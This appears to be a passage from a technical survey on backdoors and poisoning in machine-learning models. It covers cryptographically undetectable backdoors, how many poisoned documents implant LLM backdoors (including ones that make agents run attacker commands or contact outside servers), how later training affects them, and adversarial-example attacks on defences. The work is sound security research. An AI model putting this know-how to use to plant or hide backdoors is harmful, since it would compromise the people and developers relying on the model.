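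If the bank can only send queries, it cannot detect the tampering in any type of model. The company adds a check that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and ordinary inputs almost never contain one, so no feasible number of queries will find a difference. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An auditor who reads the model's code might notice the check, but still could not produce an input that triggers it.

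The stronger theorem covers an auditor who sees everything, including the parameters and the training data. It applies to a learning method called random Fourier features, which classifies an input by

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ are random, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ in such a way that $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then turns every cosine by half a circle. If $g_i\cdot k$ is 3.5, for example, $\cos(2\pi\times 0.1)=0.81$ becomes $\cos(2\pi\times 3.6)=-0.81$. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too. The trainer uses the client's data and follows the prescribed algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. (The key is easy to lose, since anyone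 who sees an altered input next to its original can subtract one from the other.)

To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to tell the rigged vectors from honest random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that telling them apart is as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. An efficient test therefore can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one unless there is an efficient algorithm for that lattice problem.

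This assumption has survived recent advances in cryptanalysis. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for problems on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. The theorem requires only that the problem be hard on lattices in general.

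The theorem covers very little of ordinary training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. In ordinary networks, gradient descent then changes the random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor would survive those changes, though they prove that the signature backdoor can. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later extension to a class of neural networks and language models, but the extension depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

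The theorem also does not show that someone who can only plant training examples has such power. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, and Kaneko's proof rules out cryptographic protection for trigger rules that enter only through labels. Even an attacker who runs the training must control the random numbers for this construction to work. A client could block it by supplying those numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them.

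## How many corrupted examples an attack needs

Someone who can plant training examples, but does not run the training, has to plant enough of them to change what the model learns from the rest of the data. Suppose a learner estimates the average of 1,000 clean points, and an attacker adds ten points that all lie in the same place, at distance 100 from the clean average. The estimate moves by

$$\frac{10\times 100}{1{,}000+10}\approx 0.99.$$

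With 100,000 clean points, the same ten move it by only about 0.01, and the attacker would need 1,000 points to shift it by 0.99 again. The clean data dilute the attack, so its effect depends on the attacker's share of the data. Researchers long assumed the same about poisoning language models, which would make the models with the most training data the hardest to poison. Experiments since 2025 contradict this assumption for backdoors.

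### Limits that apply to every learner

Kearns and Li studied an adversary that can corrupt a fixed share of the examples in any way. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below $e$ once that share reaches $e/(1+e)$. Suppose the target is an error rate below 1 percent, and two candidate rules disagree on only one kind of input, which makes up 1 percent of the data. Among 10,000 uncorrupted examples, about 100 are of that kind. The attacker adds another 100, labelled according to the wrong rule. The learner then has 100 labels supporting each rule and can only guess which is right. The attacker's share is 100 out of 10,100, or 0.99 percent, which is $e/(1+e)$ for $e=0.01$.

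This limit concerns the average error over all inputs. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit for a single input. Suppose the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to get that input right with some fixed probability. They conjectured that, in a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ corrupted ones and still get the input right. Their attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can add or remove examples.

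They proved the conjecture for several simple tasks, including pure memorisation. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated, equally common inputs, each with its own label. A learner needs on the order of $n = 1{,}000$ examples before any particular input is likely to appear. In a training set of $N = 100{,}000$ examples, that input appears about $N/n = 100$ times. If an attacker removes those 100 examples, the learner has nothing to learn the label from.

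A more general argument also supports the conjecture. Suppose the input has different correct labels in two worlds, and let $δ$ be the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two worlds. Wang and colleagues proved that telling the worlds apart takes at least on the order of $1/δ$ clean examples. They also proved that an attacker can make $N$ examples from one world look exactly like $N$ examples from the other by changing $δN$ of them on average, so the attacker needs fewer changes when the worlds are harder to tell apart.

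A voting defence comes close to the conjectured limit. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and takes the majority answer. If 500 examples are enough to learn a task, a training set of 50,000 makes 100 parts. Each corrupted example affects only the part it lands in, so an attacker needs about 50 of them to overturn a unanimous vote. If models can learn from less data, the defence can use more parts and tolerate more corrupted examples. Wang and colleagues used better data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. This doubled the number of corrupted examples that the defence provably tolerates on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of road signs, with no loss of accuracy.

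Both limits are fractions of the training set, so for a fixed task, the number of corrupted examples a learner could at best tolerate grows in proportion to the set's size.

### 250 documents at every size tested

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether dilution protects larger models. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio, so larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran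 every combination three times.

The planted behaviour was harmless. If the attack works, the model writes gibberish after a trigger word and otherwise behaves normally. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers has no visible effect at that stage, because the model will continue almost any text, including harmful text, until later training teaches it to refuse.

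To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 10 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. Text is visibly degraded when perplexity rises by 50. The trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

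In the main comparison, model size and training data grew together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden a dilution effect from the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual data are a better test, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed. In those runs too, the number of poisoned documents the model had seen mattered far more than the amount of clean text.

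The number was only roughly constant. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the output of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to break down after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250. A run with 100 poisoned documents therefore ends just before the effect would begin in the larger models.

Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the share. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective. A model's parameters change once per batch, so the researchers suspect that the attack needs a minimum number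 of separate updates as well as examples.

### Counting in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a shorter stage in which a pretrained model learns from example answers, and its datasets are small enough to vary over a wide range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger phrase made it answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. They increased the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A formula that they fitted to the results gives the success rate as

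$$0.86\,N^{-0.86^{k}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $k$ is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned examples when $N$ is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so it is only a summary of the range they tested.

The extra clean examples in this experiment were ordinary, harmless requests. The researchers always included equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful questions answered with refusals. The experiment therefore didn't test whether adding many more refusals would have weakened the attack.

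They got a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. The success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, made a much larger difference than the size of the dataset. Reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

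Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to add an unauthorised action to its normal work whenever its instructions gave a certain year as the date. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

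Pallakonda and colleagues found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by poisoned share. The backdoor took hold in none of the 18 runs with a share below 15 percent, 22 of 48 between 25 and 35 percent, 6 of 17 between 35 and 45 percent, and 17 of 20 between 55 and 65 percent. This is weak evidence against an effect of the share, because success rises across most of the range and the one dip could easily be chance. The failures at a share of nearly 50 percent are better evidence that the count matters, because they show that a large share cannot make up for too few examples. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the experiment is a much weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning, where it varied a hundredfold.

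The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2 percent of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Chance also affected the success rate near the threshold. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23 to nearly 100 percent.

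| Study | Planted behaviour | Range of training data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, from pretraining | 6–260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 |
| Same | Switch to German, from fine-tuning | 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Unauthorised action, from fine-tuning | 795–3,181 clean examples | 750 to about 1,000 |

The number of corrupted examples an attack needs depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings, so 250 is not a universal threshold. The only finding common to the experiments is that, once these are fixed, adding clean data of the kind tested does little to raise the number.

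### Damage to general quality

An attacker may instead want to make a model worse at everything. Halder and colleagues measured this kind of damage by training pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on text in which a share $r$ of the tokens was corrupt. Both models in a pair had the same design and training schedule. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law,

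$$\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}}-1\approx C\,r^{a}.$$

Under this law, the damage depends on the poisoned share of the training set. Halving that share halves the damage if $a$ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if $a$ is 2. A fixed number of corrupted documents therefore does less harm as the training set grows.

The simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. In the averaging example, a share $r$ of points at distance 100 shifts the estimate by $100r$, which raises the squared error on clean points by $10{,}000r^2$. Halder and colleagues proved that the same exponent normally appears when the training loss depends smoothly on $r$ and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum. In their language models, however, the fitted exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

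They explain this with a simplified learner whose data include rare, extreme values. Some of those values carry useful information, but accepting them also gives poisoned values more influence. The best cut-off for extreme values therefore depends on how much poison there is, and this changes the exponent. For one setting of how common extreme values are, the exponent is 0.5 when the learner has only a few clean examples of each feature. A single poisoned example can then dominate a feature, though most features receive no poison. When the learner has plenty of clean examples, the exponent is 1, and every feature receives some poison but the clean data dilute it.

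The mathematics is exact for the simplified learner, but applying it to language models depends on assumptions that the researchers leave for later work. They also poisoned larger shares of the data than the backdoor studies did, and note that very small shares need more experiments.

### Why a rare trigger can escape dilution

The toy spam filter shows how a backdoor can depend on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the training data. As before, the attacker plants adverts that contain both "prize" and "casino" and are labelled "legitimate". Suppose that training makes one pass through the messages, and that each planted advert lowers the weight of "casino" by half the spam probability the filter gives that advert at the time. The first advert scores 2.94, a spam probability of 0.95, so the weight falls by 0.47. After eight planted adverts, a message with both words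 scores −0.14 and gets through. The genuine messages never contain "casino", so they don't change its weight. If the other weights stay fixed, eight adverts are enough whether the office has 200 genuine messages or 200,000.

Dilution returns once clean data contradict the trigger. Suppose one genuine message in 1,000 is an advert with both words, correctly labelled spam. If training continues until the loss stops falling, a message with both words ends up with a score of

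$$\ln\frac{\text{genuine adverts with both words}}{\text{planted adverts with both words}}.$$

The attacker now has to plant more of these adverts than the office has genuine ones, which means more than 200 in a training set of 200,000 genuine messages and more than 2,000 in one of 2 million. Kearns and Li's attacker also had to match the number of honest examples of the disputed kind, which is zero if that kind never occurs in clean data.

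Attacks on a model's general quality are at the opposite extreme. Clean text contains many examples of ordinary words in ordinary contexts, and these dilute the effect of each corrupted document. The model's predictions on ordinary text reflect the balance of clean and corrupted examples, so the attacker's share of the training data determines the damage.

Each parameter in a neural network affects many behaviors, so clean training can disturb a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in the clean data. That would explain why the required number of poisoned examples is nearly, but not exactly, constant. The spam filter also fits the finding that packing poisoned examples into one batch weakens them, since eight adverts in one batch would cause one update instead of eight. However, none of the experiments isolates this mechanism. A direct test would add clean text in which normal writing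 follows the trigger, and measure how the required number of poisoned examples grows.

### Do the experiments conflict with the conjecture?

The Lethal Dose Conjecture gives the most corrupted examples that any defence could tolerate. This limit depends on $N/n$, which grows with the size of the training set, while the number an attack needed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues hardly changed. The experiments don't contradict the conjecture, because they used ordinary training with no defence, which may tolerate far fewer.

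Suppose the spam filter needs only 50 messages to learn that adverts with "prize" are spam. With 200,000 messages, $N/n$ is 4,000, yet ordinary training failed after eight planted adverts. The voting defence would split the messages into 4,000 parts of 50, so eight adverts could change at most eight votes, and an attacker would need to plant about 2,000 to change the result.

The same defense could be applied to language models. The smallest training set in the study contained 6 billion tokens, and 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor in a model trained on it. A developer could split the 260 billion tokens of the largest set into 43 parts of that size, train a small model on each, and let the models vote on every token. If 250 poisoned documents were spread at random, each part would get about six. To control a majority of the models, an attacker would need more than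 100 documents in each of 22 parts, or over 2,200 in total. (The formal guarantee would cover only 21 documents, because it assumes that a single corrupted document compromises the model trained on that part.) The number of poisoned documents the system could tolerate would then grow with the data, as the conjecture allows. But the developer would have 43 models with 600 million parameters each instead of one with 13 billion, and the result would probably be much less capable.

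Only a defence that reliably tolerates many times more than $N/n$ corrupted examples could contradict the conjecture, and these experiments tested no such defence. The experiments also fall partly outside the conjecture's scope, because it concerns classification, where each input has one most likely label, whereas a language model can continue a text in many acceptable ways.

### What later training does to a backdoor

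Developers train a pretrained model further before they release it, so a backdoor from pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives that training. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data can gradually weaken a backdoor. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German-switching backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

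Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent, and similar training brought the rate for Pythia close to zero. This test favoured the defender, who had to know what the backdoor made the model do, though not what triggered it.

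Preference training can have the same effect without being designed for a particular backdoor. It trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful questions when a trigger phrase was present. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) gave the attack a success rate above 90 percent. Clean preference training, by either of two common methods, then reduced that rate to nearly zero in every model.

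Sanderson and colleagues argue that this training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. With one of the methods, poisoning 5 percent of the preference data had little effect on its own but worked on models that had already learned the backdoor in fine-tuning. With the other method, the attack needed less corrupted preference data if there had been earlier poisoning. In these experiments, the poisoned preference data replaced the clean data instead of following it, so the results are only indirect evidence of what remains after clean preference training.

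Some backdoors survive a full sequence of clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. The backdoor made a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The researchers then trained the models further on clean data, first with fine-tuning, then with preference training, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. With a trigger that could occur in ordinary requests, the attack still succeeded on 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 percent of prompts, in order of model size. With a rare string as the trigger, it succeeded on 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 percent.

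These measures of success favor the attacker, because the researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the model failed even once. The attack also used about 100 million poisoned tokens, nearly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. At the same poisoned share, one style of writing the documents gave the 92.7 percent above and another gave only 3.2 percent.

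The attack weakened sharply when Hu and colleagues reduced the amount of poison, which they tested with the rare trigger on the largest model, using one run at each level. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 20.0 percent of prompts after all the later training. With 2,500 documents, which contain roughly as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250, it succeeded on 1.4 percent. A few hundred thousand poisoned tokens can therefore have a detectable effect, but the resulting attack is far from reliable. Every model in this study was trained on the same amount of text, so the results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

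Later training can strengthen a backdoor even when the new data are clean. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models send questions to an outside server. After fine-tuning, two models did this at most 0.2 percent of the time. The server returned correct answers, so using it earned rewards during reinforcement learning on clean data. The rate rose to between 40 and 98 percent on the kinds of question used in training, and to between 13 and 30 percent on new kinds. The same training failed to strengthen the backdoor in a model that had learned it from a dataset with only 2 percent poisoned examples, so the amount of earlier poison still mattered.

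These results may differ because the later training rewarded different things. Preference training that favours refusals works against a backdoor that produces harmful answers, even if the trigger never appears during that training. Training a model to use a computer doesn't specifically discourage its response to a rare trigger, and rewarding correct answers reinforces a learned behaviour that produces them. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in model size, the amount of poisoned data and the stage at which the backdoor was planted.

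### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

Souly and colleagues poisoned models of up to 13 billion parameters in pretraining, and Hu and colleagues studied models of up to 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger. If 250 documents were also enough for a training set of 26 trillion tokens, a hundred times the largest in the experiments, about one token in 62 million would be poisoned. That hundredfold extrapolation would be larger than the 43-fold range of training data that the published results cover. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold.

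The experiments also do not establish how backdoors in frontier models would respond to later training. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models across the three sizes they trained, and they expect still larger models to be at least as vulnerable. But developers of large models often add a stage of training on mostly high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the researchers do not know how that stage would affect a backdoor.

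These studies also tested simple behaviours, such as gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command, which can each be described with a single rule. An attacker might prefer something more complex, such as a model that inserts a different subtle flaw into each program it writes. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant flaws in code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish.

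## How much each kind of knowledge is worth to the attacker

An attacker can plant a backdoor with a rare trigger while knowing almost nothing about the model. An attacker who targets a finished model usually gains from knowing more, but some facts help far more than others. It is hard to tell which facts help most by comparing published attacks, because each research group chooses its own targets and budgets. Experiments that change only what the attacker knows provide better evidence.

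### Which facts include others

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, sort an attacker's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training and the defence, which has no separate entry in Biggio and Roli's list. Within each category, one piece of information ranks above another if an efficient program could compute the second from the first. Parameters rank above scores because anyone who has the parameters can run the model to get the scores. Scores rank above labels because the label is the class with the highest score. Knowing the exact architecture ranks above having a list of candidates that includes it.

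An attacker cannot always work back from a weaker kind of knowledge to a stronger one. An attacker can solve for the parameters of a small linear model from its scores, but many different parameter settings of a neural network can fit any finite set of answers.

Some kinds of knowledge can't be ranked against each other. An attacker can't get the target's scores from its architecture alone, or in general work out the architecture from the scores. The target's training data and a fresh sample from the same source can't be ranked either, since neither contains the other.

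An attacker with higher-ranked information can always do at least as well as one with lower-ranked information, by ignoring the extra. The ranking doesn't measure the size of this advantage, which may be zero if the attacker with less information already succeeds every time.

### A comparison of published attacks

To measure the differences, Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers, mostly from 2022 or later, and selected 20 for closer study. On undefended ImageNet networks, an attack using only labels succeeded 99.49 percent of the time, and one using scores succeeded 98.5 percent of the time. Four other methods each had a version that used the target's parameters and a transfer version that did not. The transfer attackers knew the target's training data and training method, but had only a list of its possible architectures.

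| Method | Without the parameters | With the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BIA | 93.48% | 97.82% |
| ATA | 79.65% | 100% |
| LGV | 72.4% | 97.1% |
| SSAH | 19.14% | 98.56% |

(The paper's summary gives the last figure as 95.56 percent, which would make the range with parameters about 96 to 100. Its more detailed results give 98.56, and only that number fits the score the paper calculates from it.)

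Fenaux and Kerschbaum took these figures from the original papers instead of rerunning the attacks, so the figures are not a controlled ranking. By these figures, labels are more useful than scores, although anyone with the scores can read off the labels. The differences must therefore come partly from the conditions of each test. The label-only attack limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, and the score attack limited the number of changed pixels. Among the transfer attacks, BIA could change each pixel by up to 10 brightness levels out of 256 and SSAH by up to 8, while ATA could change up to 1,024 pixels by any amount. LGV's paper did not specify a limit.

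The targets also differed, even between the two versions of one method. ATA's perfect score was on three vision transformers and its 79.65 percent on three convolutional networks. LGV's transfer attack succeeded 89.6 percent of the time on one network and 45.4 percent on another, a wider gap than between LGV's two averages.

The papers probably counted successes differently as well. SSAH's transfer attack has a success rate of 19.14 percent on VGG-16, but another paper in the comparison found that VGG-16 misclassifies about 30 percent of unaltered pictures. An attack can hardly have made the network more accurate, so SSAH's figure probably leaves out pictures the network already got wrong.

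Only one attack in the ImageNet comparison has usable results on defended models. This white-box attack succeeded 68.5 percent of the time on average against five networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Those networks misclassified 39.3 percent of pictures without any attack, so the attack added about 29 percentage points.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum suggest that transfer attacks may be less difficult than researchers had thought. The evidence supports this for undefended models. They also point to defended CIFAR-10 networks, on which a transfer attack seemed to match white-box attacks, with an average success rate of 47.5 percent against about 42. (The five results behind the 47.5 average 42.5, so the published figure may be a misprint.) But the two kinds of attack had different targets. On the one target that used Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, the transfer attack produced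 errors on 21.6 percent of pictures, compared with 12.9 percent without an attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the same defence with full knowledge and produced errors on 53 percent. The networks and budgets may not match exactly, but the gap suggests that knowing the parameters helps an attacker much more against a resistant model than against an ordinary one, because almost any competent attack can fool an ordinary model.

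The value of one fact also depends on what else the attacker knows. Training data add little if the attacker has the parameters, but a transfer attacker needs data to build a surrogate. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, a transfer attack that used unrelated data succeeded 47 percent of the time. Two attacks that used the target's training data, or data from the same source, succeeded 93 and 87 percent of the time. This comparison has the same weakness as the others, since the attack with unrelated data targeted a custom network.

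### Changing one fact at a time

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, avoided most of these problems by training the targets and surrogates themselves. They studied classifiers built on a backbone, a large published network already trained on general pictures. A developer who wants to recognise flowers, for example, can add new layers to a backbone and train them on flower pictures, either leaving the backbone's parameters unchanged or retraining them along with the new layers.

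The researchers built 352 classifiers from 21 families of backbones, using four datasets. They varied whether they retrained the backbone and whether they added one new layer or three. Each classifier served as the target, with the other classifiers built on the same backbone as surrogates. For example, a surrogate that used the same dataset as the target but a different number of new layers represented an attacker who knew the dataset but not the number of layers. This gave about 20,000 comparisons.

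Compared with white-box attacks, attacks lost the most effectiveness when the attacker did not know whether the developer had retrained the backbone. Not knowing the dataset mattered less, and not knowing the number of new layers mattered least.

The researchers also tried an attack that used the public backbone alone, with no surrogate classifier. Write $B(x)$ for the list of numbers that the backbone computes from picture $x$. The attack uses projected gradient descent to push the altered picture's list away from the original's:

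$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ 1-\cos\big(B(x+\delta),\,B(x)\big).$$

One simple attack doesn't require the attacker to know which classes the target distinguishes. It beat almost all the surrogate attacks and came close to white-box results.

A ResNet-50 backbone has about 23.5 million parameters and turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. If a developer leaves it unchanged and adds one linear layer to separate two classes, the developer trains only 2,049 parameters. The rest of the classifier is public, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the 2,048 numbers. Changing those numbers enough will usually change the classifier's answer, whatever the last layer's parameters are. If the classifier reported exact probabilities, the attacker could recover the missing parameters with 2,049 well-chosen queries, using the same equations as for the logistic model with three features.

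In another experiment, Arakelyan and colleagues compared knowing the backbone's weights with knowing all the other facts together. They built two matching sets of classifiers, targets and surrogates, on one ResNet-50 backbone. Each surrogate had the same dataset, new layers and choice about retraining as its target, but a different batch size, so the two ended up with different parameters. Attacks built on the surrogates did no better on average than the attack that used only the backbone.

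For an attacker who already had the backbone's weights, knowing everything else about how the developer built the target added little. The experiment can't show how much those other facts would help without the weights, because the surrogates started from the same public backbone, so the attacker who knew all the other facts effectively had the weights too. It therefore doesn't support the researchers' broader conclusion that having the weights is equivalent to knowing everything else. The experiment also used only one backbone.

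Surrogate attacks were much weaker, however, when the developer had retrained the whole backbone, and knowing more about the target then barely helped. They were also weaker on two specialised datasets, one of flowers and one of cats and dogs. Averaged by backbone, the share of altered pictures that the target got wrong was 48 to 90 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64 to 99 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, but 25 to 50 percent for flowers and 44 to 50 percent for pets. The study's shares include pictures that the target would have got wrong anyway, so the differences between datasets may not all be due to the attacks.

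The study's claim that the backbone attack beats a strong query attack deserves little weight, because the researchers allowed the query attack, the Square Attack, only ten queries per picture. In its inventors' tests, the Square Attack needed 73 queries on average to fool an ordinary ResNet-50.

### When the data are nearly enough

Training data alone can be worth almost as much to an attacker as full knowledge if the data largely determine what the model learns. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found an example in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. A Bayesian model keeps a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single setting, weights them by how well they fit the data and by its designers' prior assumptions, and averages their predictions.

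The target was a small network, with one layer of three neurons, that predicts a wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements. In the researchers' scenario, a winery misreports the measurements so that a rating agency will value a wine at 3 instead of 1.4. The table shows how far the valuation remained from 3 at the largest budget they tested for attackers with partial knowledge. Without an attack, the distance is about 1.6.

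| What the winery knows | Remaining distance from the goal |
|---|---|
| Everything | Close to 0 |
| All the training data, but not the architecture | Close to 0 |
| The seven most useful measurements | 0.43 |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The seven least useful measurements | 1.36 |

The full dataset contains 4,898 wines, and different small models trained on it probably learn much the same relationship between measurements and quality. The winery can therefore train its own model and develop the attack on that. This approach is less reliable against a large image network, as Katzir and Elovici's experiment with retrained CIFAR-10 networks showed.

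Arce and colleagues also describe a case where secrecy worked. The target was a linear model with two features, and the attacker had to use different data from the same source and different prior assumptions. Small attacks on the model's prediction did about as well as attacks with full knowledge, but larger ones did worse. Attacks meant to make the model less certain without changing its prediction failed at every budget, probably because a model's uncertainty depends on which examples it was trained on. Another sample from the same source gives a similar average relationship but has gaps in different places.

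### Knowing the defence

None of the 83 papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected used information about a defence, so their comparison cannot show how much such information helps an attacker. The best evidence comes from researchers who attacked published defences again, using knowledge of how those defences worked.

Suppose a defence for the linear classifier with 10,000 features rounds every feature to the nearest tenth before computing the score. A tiny change to a feature usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient, then move every feature by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign. About half of the features cross to the next tenth and change by 0.1, while the others stay the same. The average change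 is still 0.05, so the score moves by about 5, as it did without the defence.

Athalye and colleagues used the same idea against real defences. They examined nine from papers accepted at a leading conference in 2018, all of which were said to resist white-box attacks but had no proof. Seven worked mainly by making gradients useless, and they defeated six of these completely and one partially.

One of the seven resized each picture at random and added a random border. Its designers' strongest attack left an accuracy of 32.8 percent, and they described an attack on a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions of the picture,

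$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x,y),$$

where each $r_i$ is one set of random choices. Accuracy fell to zero. Another defence used an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it. Its designers reported an accuracy of 46 percent under attack, and the new attack reduced this to 9 percent. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training doesn't rely on hidden gradients, and its accuracy of 47 percent was consistent with its designers' claims.

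The designers of the failed defences knew everything about them, so the original tests did not fail for lack of information. How much an attacker gains from knowing a defence depends on their skill in using that knowledge. An attacker may also get around hidden gradients without studying the defence in detail. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a model on which adversarial examples transferred from another model worked better than a direct white-box attack.

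Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had passed an adaptive test, substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, and found that most gave no real protection.

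The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Some had combined their defence with adversarial training and got a less resistant model than adversarial training alone produces. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences.

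*Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that the inventors of AutoAttack, a standard test, re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that many reported robustness figures were too high by over ten percentage points. But AutoAttack applies the same four attacks to every model, so a good result doesn't rule out a better attack designed for that model's defence.

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

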